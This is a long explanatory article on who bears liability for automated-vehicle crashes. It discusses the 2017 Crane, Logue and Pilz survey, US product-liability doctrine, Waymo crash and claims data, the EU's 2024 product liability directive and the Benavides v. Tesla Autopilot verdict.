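# Who is liable when an automated vehicle crashes: the 2017 survey by Crane, Logue and Pilz

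## What is the 2017 survey, and why does it expect liability to move from drivers to manufacturers?

*A Survey of Legal Issues Arising from the Deployment of Autonomous and Connected Vehicles* (2017) is a law review article of about 130 pages on how US law applies to self-driving cars and to connected cars, which exchange radio messages with other cars or with roadside equipment. Daniel A. Crane, Kyle D. Logue and Bryce C. Pilz wrote it while on the University of Michigan Law School faculty. It covers regulation, supply contracts, cybersecurity, insurance, public subsidy and tort law, which lets an injured person sue for compensation. The discussion of who pays for a crash is mainly in a few pages on insurance and a longer part on tort.

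The university's Mobility Transformation Center, a partnership with industry, funded the research. Ford, General Motors, Toyota and the insurer State Farm were among the center's leading partners, and the three authors acknowledge that conversations with member companies helped them. Companies with a stake in who pays for crashes were therefore close to the work, although on crash liability the authors mostly describe the law and predict where it will lead, and recommend little. They circulated a draft, discussed it at a conference at the law school on April 15, 2016, and revised it in response to comments. They published the survey first as a working paper, Crane, Logue and Pilz (2016), *A Survey of Legal Issues*, and then in the *Michigan Telecommunications and Technology Law Review*. Their stated goal was to survey the issues and provide "a framework for future analysis".

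Although the survey is dated 2017, most of the text describes early 2016. The authors call federal hearings planned for April 2016 "upcoming" and describe their own conference as "to be held". Google's self-driving project had then covered about 1.4 million test miles with a human supervisor on board. The project later became the company Waymo, which by June 2026 counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver. "Currently" in the survey is best read as about March 2016, and the passages on technology and regulation as history. Its account of the basic tort rules, which are decades older than the cars, is probably less out of date.

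The survey's terminology is also out of date. Crane and colleagues use the five levels of automation that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, set out in 2013. A six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, has replaced those levels, but they mention it only in a footnote.

| Level | NHTSA 2013, as in the survey | SAE, the current scale |
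|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything | The driver does everything, perhaps with warnings or brief emergency help |
| 1 | The car automates a single function, such as adaptive cruise control | The car steers or controls speed |
| 2 | Several functions work together in limited situations, as in Tesla's Autopilot | The car steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road |
| 3 | The car drives in some conditions, and the driver must be able to take over | The car drives in some conditions and asks the driver to take over when it needs to |
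| 4 | The car drives for the whole trip | The car drives without needing a human, within set limits such as certain cities or weather |
| 5 | No such level | The car drives wherever a person could |

Level 4 causes the most confusion because in the survey it means a car that can handle an entire trip, whereas in studies from 2026 it usually means a taxi that keeps to certain streets. The survey's term "autonomous vehicle" covers NHTSA levels 3 and 4, and "automated vehicle" covers any level of machine control.

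### Where a crash loss goes today

Claims against bad drivers are usually based on negligence, which is liability for harm that a person causes by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took every sensible precaution. Product liability law makes sellers liable for harm caused by defects in what they sold. Crane and colleagues trace it as a separate branch of law to *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a 1963 California case in which the court held sellers of defective products strictly liable. The American Law Institute, a private body whose Restatements summarize US common law, soon adopted the rule.

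A car can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. A manufacturing defect is a flaw the maker never intended, such as a cracked brake line in one car. A design defect is in the plans, so every unit has it. Failure to warn means missing or inadequate warnings or instructions. The term "strict liability" fits manufacturing defects best, because most courts judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, a test that Crane and colleagues note is close to negligence. The victim must also prove that the defect caused the harm, and how much harm there was. In most states, carelessness by the driver reduces what the manufacturer owes.

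Suppose the driver of an ordinary car glances at a phone and hits the vehicle in front. In a state with fault-based insurance, the injured person claims against the careless driver, and that driver's liability insurer pays. In a no-fault state, each driver's own insurer covers most of the loss, and lawsuits play a small part. Under either system, the carmaker pays only in the rare case where someone can attribute the loss to a defect. Even then, Crane and colleagues write, car buyers bear most of the cost through higher new-car prices, whether the manufacturer pays the claim itself or its insurer pays and raises the manufacturer's premiums.

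In *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, uses NHTSA's estimates for 2010 to break down who bore the economic cost of US crashes. Private insurers covered 54 percent and victims themselves about a quarter. Governments paid 8 percent, and the remaining 12 percent fell on the public through delays, extra fuel and pollution. Most states required drivers to carry only $25,000 of liability insurance per death. Moving liability to a manufacturer could therefore help a badly hurt victim a good deal, but only, Smith says, if it makes more of the cost recoverable.

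### What changes when the car drives

Crane and colleagues write that "most commentators agree" that liability will shift from drivers to manufacturers, citing a RAND Corporation guide and a report by Dorothy Glancy and others. They reason that the more of the driving a machine does, the fewer crashes a human can cause, so the industry will be responsible for a larger share of the remaining crashes. They treat this as almost true by definition. "This is part of what ACV means", they write, using their abbreviation for autonomous or connected vehicles. They are predicting the shift, and do not say in this passage that manufacturers ought to pay.

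The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because showing that the machine was driving is not enough to make the manufacturer liable. Under existing law, somebody still has to prove a defect, and a driving mistake by software is not automatically one. Companies could accept liability voluntarily. In October 2015, Volvo's president said the company would "accept full liability" when one of its cars was in autonomous mode, and Google and Mercedes made similar statements. A statute could also make manufacturers pay without proof of a defect, though Crane and colleagues thought a scheme modeled on workers' compensation unlikely any time soon.

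Crane, Logue and Pilz expect premiums to fall for drivers' liability cover and for cover that pays a driver's own medical bills and lost income. They expect manufacturers' product liability premiums to rise. They are less sure about cover for damage to the car, because there should be fewer crashes but a car full of sensors costs more to repair. They worry more about convoy crashes and hacking. If automated cars travel in tight convoys, one failure could wreck many vehicles at once, and insurers would struggle to price that risk at first. Hacking is a harder problem because courts have often treated a criminal's act as the legal cause of harm, even where a careless company made it possible. If courts treated hacked cars the same way, victims and their insurers would bear the losses. Overall, though, they consider the new risks insurable without government subsidy.

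### The 90 percent and 2 percent figures

The survey bases its account of present-day losses on what it calls a commonly cited statistic: driver error accounts for 90 percent of crashes, and a defective car alone for only 2 percent. It cites NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page fact sheet whose numbers are slightly different and mean something else. Between July 2005 and December 2007, investigators visited the scenes of 5,470 crashes and normally assigned each crash one "critical reason". In the results, weighted to represent the country, that reason was attributed to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, the vehicle in 2 percent and the environment in 2 percent, and was unknown in the rest.

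A critical reason is often the last failure in a chain of events. NHTSA warned readers not to treat it as the cause of the crash or a finding of fault. If a driver brakes too late at a badly designed junction, the critical reason is assigned to the driver rather than to the junction's design.

The 2 percent figure calls for even more caution. Investigators inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they mostly found visible problems, such as those with tires and brakes, and would have missed a software fault. The category also includes worn-out parts, and a bald tire is normally the owner's responsibility, not a legal defect. Smith cites a 1985 estimate that vehicle problems are the sole cause of 2 percent of crashes and a partial cause of another 10 percent. The survey's wording ("solely") fits that study better than the one in its footnote. Smith adds that design can contribute to apparent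 human error, as when two pedals are so close together that a driver hits the wrong one.

So neither number measures what carmakers pay. They do make it plausible that manufacturers bear little of today's loss, and the survey's argument depends only on that. They don't show that automation would prevent 94 percent of crashes, since automated vehicles make errors of their own.

### A larger share of a smaller total

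As an invented example, suppose 100 crashes happen in a year at an average cost of $50,000, and manufacturers pay 2 percent of the $5 million total, or $100,000. Now suppose automation cuts the number to 20 crashes at the same average cost, and manufacturers pay 80 percent. The total falls to $1 million, but the manufacturers' bill rises to $800,000. Everyone else's bill falls from $4.9 million to $200,000.

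Manufacturers pay the number of crashes times the average cost of a crash times their share of that cost. In this example, crashes fell to a fifth of their earlier number while the manufacturers' share rose fortyfold, so manufacturers pay eight times as much if the average cost stays the same. Crashes would have to drop from 100 to 2.5 for manufacturers to pay no more than before at an 80 percent share.

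Crane and colleagues caution that a larger share of liability for the industry does not necessarily mean more product liability suits, or a higher success rate for those who sue. A share can indeed rise while the count falls. In the invented example, though, the number of crashes that manufacturers pay for rises from two to 16. The number of suits would stay flat only if crashes became extremely rare, if manufacturers paid without being sued, or if victims found defects too hard to prove to be worth suing over. Victims would fare very differently in each case, and Crane and colleagues do not say which they expect.

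Smith made a similar forecast, that the automated driving industry will probably bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie". He explains more fully than Crane and colleagues why the total should shrink. Automated cars won't drive drunk, their developers can correct a fault across a whole fleet by remote update, and regulators and buyers are unlikely to accept them unless they are safer. He also warns that if automation halves the crash rate per mile and people then travel twice as many miles, the number of crashes won't change.

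Smith also worries that automated cars, though safer, may look more expensive than ordinary ones. A manufacturer that expects to pay for crashes will include that cost in the car's price, while the buyer of an ordinary car leaves part of the cost of future crashes to victims and the public. Smith thinks selling rides might work better than selling cars, because a company could recover its liability costs gradually through fares. His numbers assume that every trip on every road is automated, which he calls "pure fantasy" and assumes only to keep the comparison simple.

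### What the robotaxi record adds

In 2017 Smith could fairly call it premature to say that driverless cars were already safer than conventional ones, since no company had driven enough miles to show it. Waymo, at least, now has. The best outside study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, leaving out freeways, and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles against 4.06 for humans, or 68 percent fewer. They also had 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries per mile, partly because about half the Waymo cars that crashed were empty.

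Waymo's own figures are more favorable. Over its 271.3 million miles, the company reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of streets, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death. It raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. An earlier company study of 56.7 million miles found the largest drop in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). It is reassuring that the insurers' researchers and the company agree, but in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer "on a limited scale", which is a fair qualification. The results are little evidence about other companies, and no evidence about driver-assistance systems in private cars.

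The evidence supports the prediction that total crash costs will fall, but the prediction that manufacturers will bear a larger share of them looks less certain. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be the main contributor in only 5 of its 64 crashes, and possibly in 5 more. In most of the others, a human driver's insurer would presumably pay. In the invented example, 68 percent fewer crashes would leave 32, costing $1.6 million. If the loss simply followed the main contributor, the company would pay between $125,000 and $250,000, which is more than $100,000 but far less than $800,000. This calculation is rough, because the researchers worked from the companies' own crash reports and a main contributor is not the same as a liable party. Still, it suggests that manufacturers would bear an 80 percent share only when few humans drive, because people will keep causing most of the crashes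 while they share the road with robotaxis.

Insurance claims are a closer measure of liability than crash counts. Researchers from the reinsurer Swiss Re and from Waymo itself compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes their 2024 results, in which Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety aids, Waymo had 86 and 90 percent fewer. These figures don't reflect the size of each claim, so a few very expensive ones could make the comparison less favorable to Waymo. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an insurers' trade association, wants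 credible data on severity, causation and repair costs as well as frequency before its members price automated miles differently.

This evidence also comes from a different arrangement than the one Crane, Logue and Pilz assume when they discuss insurance, in which an owner buys a policy for the car and a separate company manufactures it. Waymo develops the driving system and also runs the taxis, so a person it injures may be able to claim against it as the operator, as they might against any taxi company, without proving a defect.

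## What must a victim prove when the design or the software is blamed?

Someone hurt by a privately owned automated vehicle has no taxi operator to sue. That person, like any victim who wants to sue the company that designed the vehicle, usually brings a product liability claim. Crane and colleagues say the victim must prove a defect, causation and damage.

To prove causation, the victim must show that the harm would not have happened without the defect and that it was a reasonably foreseeable result. Even if the defect did not cause the crash, the victim can argue that poor design made the injuries worse than they should have been, which lawyers call a crashworthiness claim. Recoverable losses include medical bills, repairs, lost income, and pain and suffering. Most states also allow punitive damages if the manufacturer was reckless or worse. If the driver was also careless, this can reduce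 the award or, in a few states, defeat the claim entirely.

Most of this is familiar from ordinary crash cases. With an automated vehicle, the hard part is the defect.

### When is a design defective?

Most US courts use the reasonable-alternative-design test from the third Restatement. A design is defective if the manufacturer could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative, and leaving it out makes the car "not reasonably safe". In practice, the court weighs the cost of the alternative against the harm it would have prevented.

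As an invented example, suppose a manufacturer could have spent $3 million on a software update that would have prevented two injuries costing $2 million each. Omitting the update looks unreasonable, because it would have saved $4 million. But if the update would also have made some cars brake for obstacles that aren't there, causing crashes that cost $1.5 million, its benefit falls to $2.5 million. That is less than the update costs, so the claim fails.

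This arithmetic doesn't matter if the factory installs the wrong version of the software. The car then departs from its intended design, so it has a manufacturing defect, and the manufacturer is liable "even though all possible care was exercised".

Some states use a consumer-expectations test instead, under which a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others combine the two tests. Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), point out that courts have found consumer expectations a poor guide to complex technology that buyers don't understand. The test could still help victims in simple cases, because few jurors would expect a properly working car to run a red light.

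Marchant, a law professor, and Bazzi, a computer scientist, also doubt that juries will weigh costs and benefits as an engineer would. Before a crash, a designer has to choose among almost unlimited possible improvements, but afterward the victim's expert needs to find only the one that would have prevented it. That improvement may be a few lines of code that seem to cost almost nothing.

Crane, Logue and Pilz also expect juries to focus on the kind of crash in the case. General Motors argued in court that its pickup trucks with side-mounted fuel tanks were safer overall, because rivals' rear-mounted tanks did worse in rear-end collisions. Juries largely ignored the argument. One in Georgia awarded $101 million in punitive damages, although an appeals court overturned the verdict. In the invented example, a jury that ignored the false-braking crashes would compare $4 million with $3 million,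 and the manufacturer would lose a case it should win on the full figures.

### How strict is strict liability?

Crane and colleagues write that product liability has "largely supplanted" negligence in suits against carmakers. They mean that plaintiffs who lose on product liability typically lose on negligence too. Judges spend most of their opinions on the product liability claim, and when they discuss negligence, their analysis is almost identical to their analysis of product liability.

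Negligence and product liability overlap because of the design test. In principle, negligence is about how the manufacturer behaved, while product liability is about the condition of the car. But to decide whether an alternative design was reasonable, a jury has to ask, more or less, what a reasonable designer would have done. Marchant and Bazzi explain that states added this reasonableness requirement because pure strict liability seemed too harsh on manufacturers. They still think a product liability claim is usually easier to win than a negligence claim, whereas Crane and colleagues see little difference in practice. Any advantage is probably largest where the victim does not have to show that a better design was reasonable, as with manufacturing defects or in states that use the consumer-expectations test.

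Crane, Logue and Pilz also go too far in stating that Michigan is the only state that does not recognize strict product liability. North Carolina's product liability statute rules out strict liability in tort, and courts in Delaware, Massachusetts and Virginia have declined to adopt it, though warranty law there provides some of the same protection. The Michigan case they describe, *Curry v. Meijer* (2009), is also narrower than their claim, because it concerned a seller that had not made the product. The error matters less in design cases, because the test in most other states is close to negligence.

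### Finding the fault in the code

Several people told Crane and colleagues that fault is much harder to establish from lines of code than from broken mechanical parts. Crane and colleagues present this as a problem for defendants, because a blameless company may be unable to show that someone else's software was the sole cause of a failure, and so may have to pay part of the damages. The problem is at least as serious for victims, who must prove a defect. Marchant and Bazzi add that most machine-learning systems are "black boxes", whose decisions people usually cannot trace.

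Experts who can examine such a system are expensive, and Smith warned in 2017 that the expense could keep people with minor injuries from suing. Product liability suits over vehicles were already rare. Marchant and Bazzi report that fewer than 200 a year were resolved, and fewer than 50 in the years just before they wrote, compared with at least 5,000 negligence claims a year over driving.

The Restatement's malfunction rule may spare the victim much of this work. It lets a court infer a defect without anyone identifying it, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of something else. If the brakes of a new car fail on the drive home from the dealer, the buyer may not need to show which part broke. Crane and colleagues mention the rule only in a footnote on parts suppliers, but Marchant and Bazzi give it a much larger role. They expect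 victims to argue that when an automated car breaks a traffic law, the violation is enough to show a defect, and they think judges and juries will probably agree. That argument is persuasive when a car runs a red light, but less so when it brakes slightly late for a swerving cyclist, since a system with no identifiable flaw might do the same.

Marchant and Bazzi go through the defenses open to a manufacturer whose car broke a traffic law, and think poorly of most of them:

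- **Nobody has identified the flaw.** Even if a court insists on a specific defect, an expert with the benefit of hindsight will almost certainly find something that could have worked better.
- **The system was state of the art.** Only some states allow this defense.
- **The situation was unforeseeable.** Suppose a car drives through a red light because it mistook a green balloon for a green signal. A jury would probably reply that the company knew its product might behave dangerously in situations it had not anticipated.
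- **The car chose the lesser harm.** A manufacturer might be excused if the car hit one thing to avoid a worse collision, but such cases should be rare.
- **Someone else was responsible.** They consider this the likeliest defense, with the blame going to a supplier or to a human who was supposed to be supervising.

### Updates after the sale

Under the Restatement, a product is defective if the defect existed "at the time of sale or distribution". The alternative design must also come from that time, so a victim can't rely on safer products that appeared later. This works well enough for a fuel tank, whose design stays the same after sale, but an automated car may be running quite different software two years after its owner bought it.

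If a car was reasonably safe when sold and a later update made it dangerous, the test, read literally, would not cover the defect. The malfunction rule has the same problem, since it also refers to defects that existed at the time of sale. A victim could argue that each update is a new distribution and should be judged as of its own date, but that argument works best if the software counts as a product in its own right. It also doesn't help a victim who complains that the company had a fix and never sent it.

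Marchant and Bazzi think software updates give manufacturers an advantage. Victims often prove a design defect by pointing to a string of similar accidents, and a company that corrects its whole fleet after the first one should avoid that pattern. But they ask how sure a company must be of a problem before it sends a fix, and what happens if the fix introduces new bugs.

### What should a machine driver be compared with?

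In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across an unlit road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Marchant and Bazzi think a human driver would probably have hit her too. But the car had lidar, a laser sensor that works in the dark, and it reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash. That was enough time to stop, but Uber had disabled the automatic braking. The car arguably did no worse than a careful human would have, but it fell far short of what such a car can do. Uber settled with her relatives, so no court had to decide whether to judge the car against a careful human or against what such a car can do.

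Marchant and Bazzi predict that courts will mainly compare automated vehicles with other automated vehicles. They rely on cases in which Honda defended its all-terrain vehicles by comparing them with snowmobiles and motorcycles, and courts rejected the comparison because those were different products. If the same reasoning applies, a manufacturer can't defend its car by showing that a person would have crashed too. A demanding version of this standard would compare each system with the best one available. The maker of the second-safest system could then be liable for every crash that the safest would have avoided, even if both systems drove far better than people.

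A third possibility is to judge the fleet's overall record. Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar whom Marchant and Bazzi cite, argues that a system at least twice as safe as human drivers in testing should count as reasonably safe. By the insurers' figures, Waymo would meet that standard, because its rate of police-reportable crashes is less than a third of the human rate. The pickup cases are the main precedent against this approach. Marchant and Bazzi also compare it with vaccines, whose manufacturers can't defeat an injured patient's claim by pointing to the people the vaccine protected. They think it makes economic sense for all users to share the cost of such injuries, but warn that large awards can drive a beneficial product off the market. They expect a good overall record to help a manufacturer mostly against punitive damages.

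Their prediction has the most support in existing cases, but those cases involve fuel tanks and all-terrain vehicles, and a court could reasonably treat driving differently.

The choice also affects how much manufacturers pay overall. In the insurers' study, Waymo's car was the main or possible main contributor in only 10 of 64 crashes. If victims can argue that a better system would have avoided the crash despite the other driver's mistake, the company could face claims over some of the other 54. General Motors faced a similar lawsuit from a motorcyclist who collided with one of its self-driving cars in San Francisco in 2017. It settled, although the police report blamed only the motorcyclist.

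### Hackers and license terms

Suits over hacked computers often fail in the United States, but Crane and colleagues show that many of the reasons would not apply to a crash. Courts usually dismiss claims from people who have not yet been harmed, such as the car owners in *Cahen v. Toyota*, who complained only that someone might hack their vehicles in future. Courts also tend to reject tort claims for purely financial loss. A person injured in a crash faces neither obstacle. Software licenses commonly disclaim all warranties and cap damages, but in most states such terms do not bar claims for physical injury.

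The hacker's own crime is a more serious obstacle to a negligence claim. The victim usually has to show that the crime was "highly foreseeable", and knowing in general that attacks happen may not be enough. But Michael Scott, a law professor whom the survey cites, argues that software companies can hardly claim to be surprised by attacks when websites publish their security flaws. Courts have also held some providers of key infrastructure liable despite a third party's malicious act, and might treat a network of connected cars the same way. Crane and colleagues call this "an unsettled area of the law".

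Crane, Logue and Pilz suggest that the SAFETY Act, a federal statute of 2002, may offer companies some of the best protection. It limits the liability of sellers whose anti-terrorism technology the Department of Homeland Security has approved. But it covers only attacks that meet its definition of terrorism, so it probably would not apply if a thief hacked one car and crashed it.

### Is software a product?

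Crane and colleagues thought the principles of product liability "would seem to apply equally strongly" to companies that write driving software. They found very few supporting cases, mostly commercial disputes about money. Reed Smith's *Courts redefining software as product generates new risks* gives the usual reasons courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product: it is intangible, companies license it more often than they sell it, and the Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property.

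Whether software counts as a product should seldom stop a claim against the carmaker, because a car is plainly a product and its code is part of the car. The question matters more when the victim sues a separate software company. Rustad (2023), in *Products Liability for Software Defects in Driverless Cars*, proposes making those companies strictly liable for dangerously defective code, partly so that they can no longer use their license terms to avoid liability.

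The survey suggested that courts' reluctance to treat software as a product "may be tenuous", and several courts have since moved away from it. In litigation over social media addiction, a federal court in California considered separately whether each function that the plaintiffs called defective resembled a tangible product. According to Bexis (2025), the court found a tangible counterpart for every function it analyzed, and another court then took a similar approach to safety features in Uber's app.

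In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed past a motion to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (Winston & Strawn, *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?*, 2025). The court treated the app as a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, not from the ideas or expressions in it (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). Driving software should pass that test more easily, because a braking error has nothing to do with expression. Character.AI agreed to settle several suits in January 2026 (SoftwareSeni, *Beyond Section 230*), so *Garcia* never established final liability.

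Other courts have disagreed, and *Are Apps Products?* (Sanchez, 2026) finds trial courts inconsistent. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features, but that the court had refused to extend product liability to them. The plaintiff therefore won on negligence alone, which Crane and colleagues considered rare in suits against carmakers. If a court decides that a driving-software company does not sell a product, negligence could become the victim's main claim again.

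### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Cars first supplied on or before that date stay under the older rules. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the date from December 9. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

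Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), lost data, and damage to property other than the defective product. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. It also excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

Victims must still prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but they get more help than in most US courts. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

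The directive avoids much of the difficulty that updates raise about the time of sale. A manufacturer that still controls a car's software can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose later, whether from a bad update or from the lack of one needed for safety. It can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Hacking makes less difference than in the United States, because a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm. The manufacturer also can't limit its liability to the victim by contract.

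The directive is less clear about what to compare a machine driver with. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. That could mean the safety of a careful human driver or a higher standard. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a victim would need to show more than that a competitor's car would have stopped in time.

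## Who is responsible when the driver was supposed to take over?

Most automated cars on sale still need a driver to watch the road. After a crash, the manufacturer can reply that it told the driver to pay attention, so the case often depends on the third kind of product defect, failure to warn. Crane and colleagues expected every car short of full automation to have a system that prompts the driver to take over, and they expected lawsuits over how well those prompts work and how drivers respond to them.

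### When is a warning enough?

A seller is liable for failure to warn if foreseeable use of the product creates an unreasonable risk of harm, the likelihood or severity of that harm is not apparent to the user, and the warnings or instructions are inadequate. The usual justification is that the seller knows the risks best and can reduce them most cheaply. Buyers also need this information to decide whether the product is worth the risk.

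Ignoring a warning is a form of misuse that normally defeats the user's claim if the danger of ignoring the warning was evident, ignoring it caused the injury, and the manufacturer had no simple way or apparent reason to remove the danger through design. The last condition matters most for cars. Manufacturers can foresee that some people will ignore warnings, so most courts give them a separate duty to remove a danger through design where that is reasonable. If software could keep a driving system from switching on where it doesn't work safely, a warning in the manual may not be enough. The misuse defense also fails if the warning itself was inadequate.

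Crane and colleagues describe four ways in which a driver's response to warnings could matter in court:

1. The driver ignores a warning before the trip, for example about bad weather or a missing software update.
2. The driver tampers with the warning system so that it stays silent in unsafe conditions.
3. The driver reacts too slowly to an unexpected alert to take over.
4. The driver overreacts to such an alert, perhaps by jerking the wheel.

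In the first two cases, a court would ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the driver's conduct and prevented it, for example by disabling automated driving. In the other two, the car's recorded data would probably show what the driver did. A jury would then hear from an expert on human behavior and decide whether a better design or warning would have helped.

### Pilots and garbage trucks

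Automated warnings were rare in older products, so Crane and colleagues had few cases and reasoned from cases about other machines. In *McLennan v. American Eurocopter* (2001), a helicopter ran out of fuel and crashed. The pilot blamed the fuel gauge and argued that the manufacturer should have warned him it might be inaccurate. The appeals court ruled against him because he had already disregarded many warnings and there was no evidence that he would have heeded another.

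A second helicopter case had the opposite result. A pilot asked his mechanic to leave an oil-pressure warning light disconnected for the flight back to base. The gearbox failed on the way, and the pilot died in the crash. The jury implicitly found that disconnecting the light had not caused the crash. But the manufacturer had certified the gearbox after it failed airworthiness tests, and Crane and colleagues wonder whether the result would have been the same without that fact.

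In *McAdams v. Pak-Mor* (1980), a garbage truck's compactor blade caught a man's hand. The jury found the truck defective but also found that he had voluntarily accepted the risk. The appeals court ordered a new trial. An expert had testified that people who see trash falling out automatically push it back and then can't pull their hand away in time. Because the man knew the danger and was usually careful, he was more likely to have acted by reflex than by choice.

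Crane and colleagues compare a driver who disables or mishandles a warning with a pilot. The comparison is weak in most respects, because a pilot trains to monitor instruments and usually follows a checklist, while a car buyer may get no training. Pilots are also expected to follow the manual before takeoff, but few drivers consult one before a trip. In *Kay v. Cessna*, another case in the survey, the court held that a plane did not need a warning light for a failed rear engine, because the pre-takeoff procedures in the manual would have revealed the failure.

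The reflex in *McAdams* seems a better guide to how an ordinary person reacts to a sudden alarm. *McLennan* is still useful on causation, because someone who has ignored twenty warnings would probably have ignored one more, whether or not they were trained as a pilot.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The main test so far is a lawsuit over a crash near Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. Beth Bloom, the federal judge in southern Florida who heard the case, set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot would have held the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but he was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two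 people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

About a minute before the crash, the car showed McGee a visual alert that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The car later detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off and displayed another visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, when a car at that speed would have been about 150 feet away.

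McGee admitted he knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that watching for stop signs was his job. He also accepted that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. But he testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

The plaintiffs claimed that the warnings were inadequate and that the design was defective in three ways. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on that road, although the manual said its steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads. The car checked the driver's attention through hands on the wheel, without a camera. Its emergency braking responded only to obstacles in its own lane. Bloom let both claims go to trial but dismissed the claims of manufacturing defects and negligent misrepresentation. According to Stempel (2025), Bloom allowed the warning claim partly because drivers might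 have trouble finding Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

McGee's record with Autopilot affects the two surviving claims differently. In three months he had 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and he often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Under the reasoning in *McLennan*, such a driver would probably have ignored a better warning too, which weakens the failure-to-warn claim. The same record strengthens the design claim, because Tesla's data showed that warnings were not changing his behavior, and Tesla did not significantly restrict his use. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, an expert for the victims thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

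The case partly fits the first two of the survey's four situations. McGee used Autopilot on a kind of road the manual warned against, and he got around the lockouts without tampering with anything. The case doesn't fit the third, because nobody could fairly call him slow to respond to an alert that came 1.65 seconds before impact. It is closer to a possibility that Crane and colleagues mention separately, in which the warning system is defective because it misses a danger or alerts the driver too late.

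### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent (Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025)). McGee was not a defendant, because the victims' side had sued him separately and settled, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)).

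In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash, that he had neither read nor followed its warnings, and that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented it. It also argued that evidence about Elon Musk's public statements and about other accidents had prejudiced the jury. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Electrek (2026), an electric-vehicle news site, reported that Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement.

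Tesla has a reasonable argument on causation. The victims' own experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. Other drivers run the same stop sign in cars without such a system. But McGee testified that he expected the car to stop, which is direct evidence that he relied on Autopilot. Assigning Tesla one-third of the responsibility seems defensible on those facts.

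The punitive award looks more vulnerable. Tesla relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court ruled out punitive damages on what Tesla calls a materially identical record. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the federal appeals court to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

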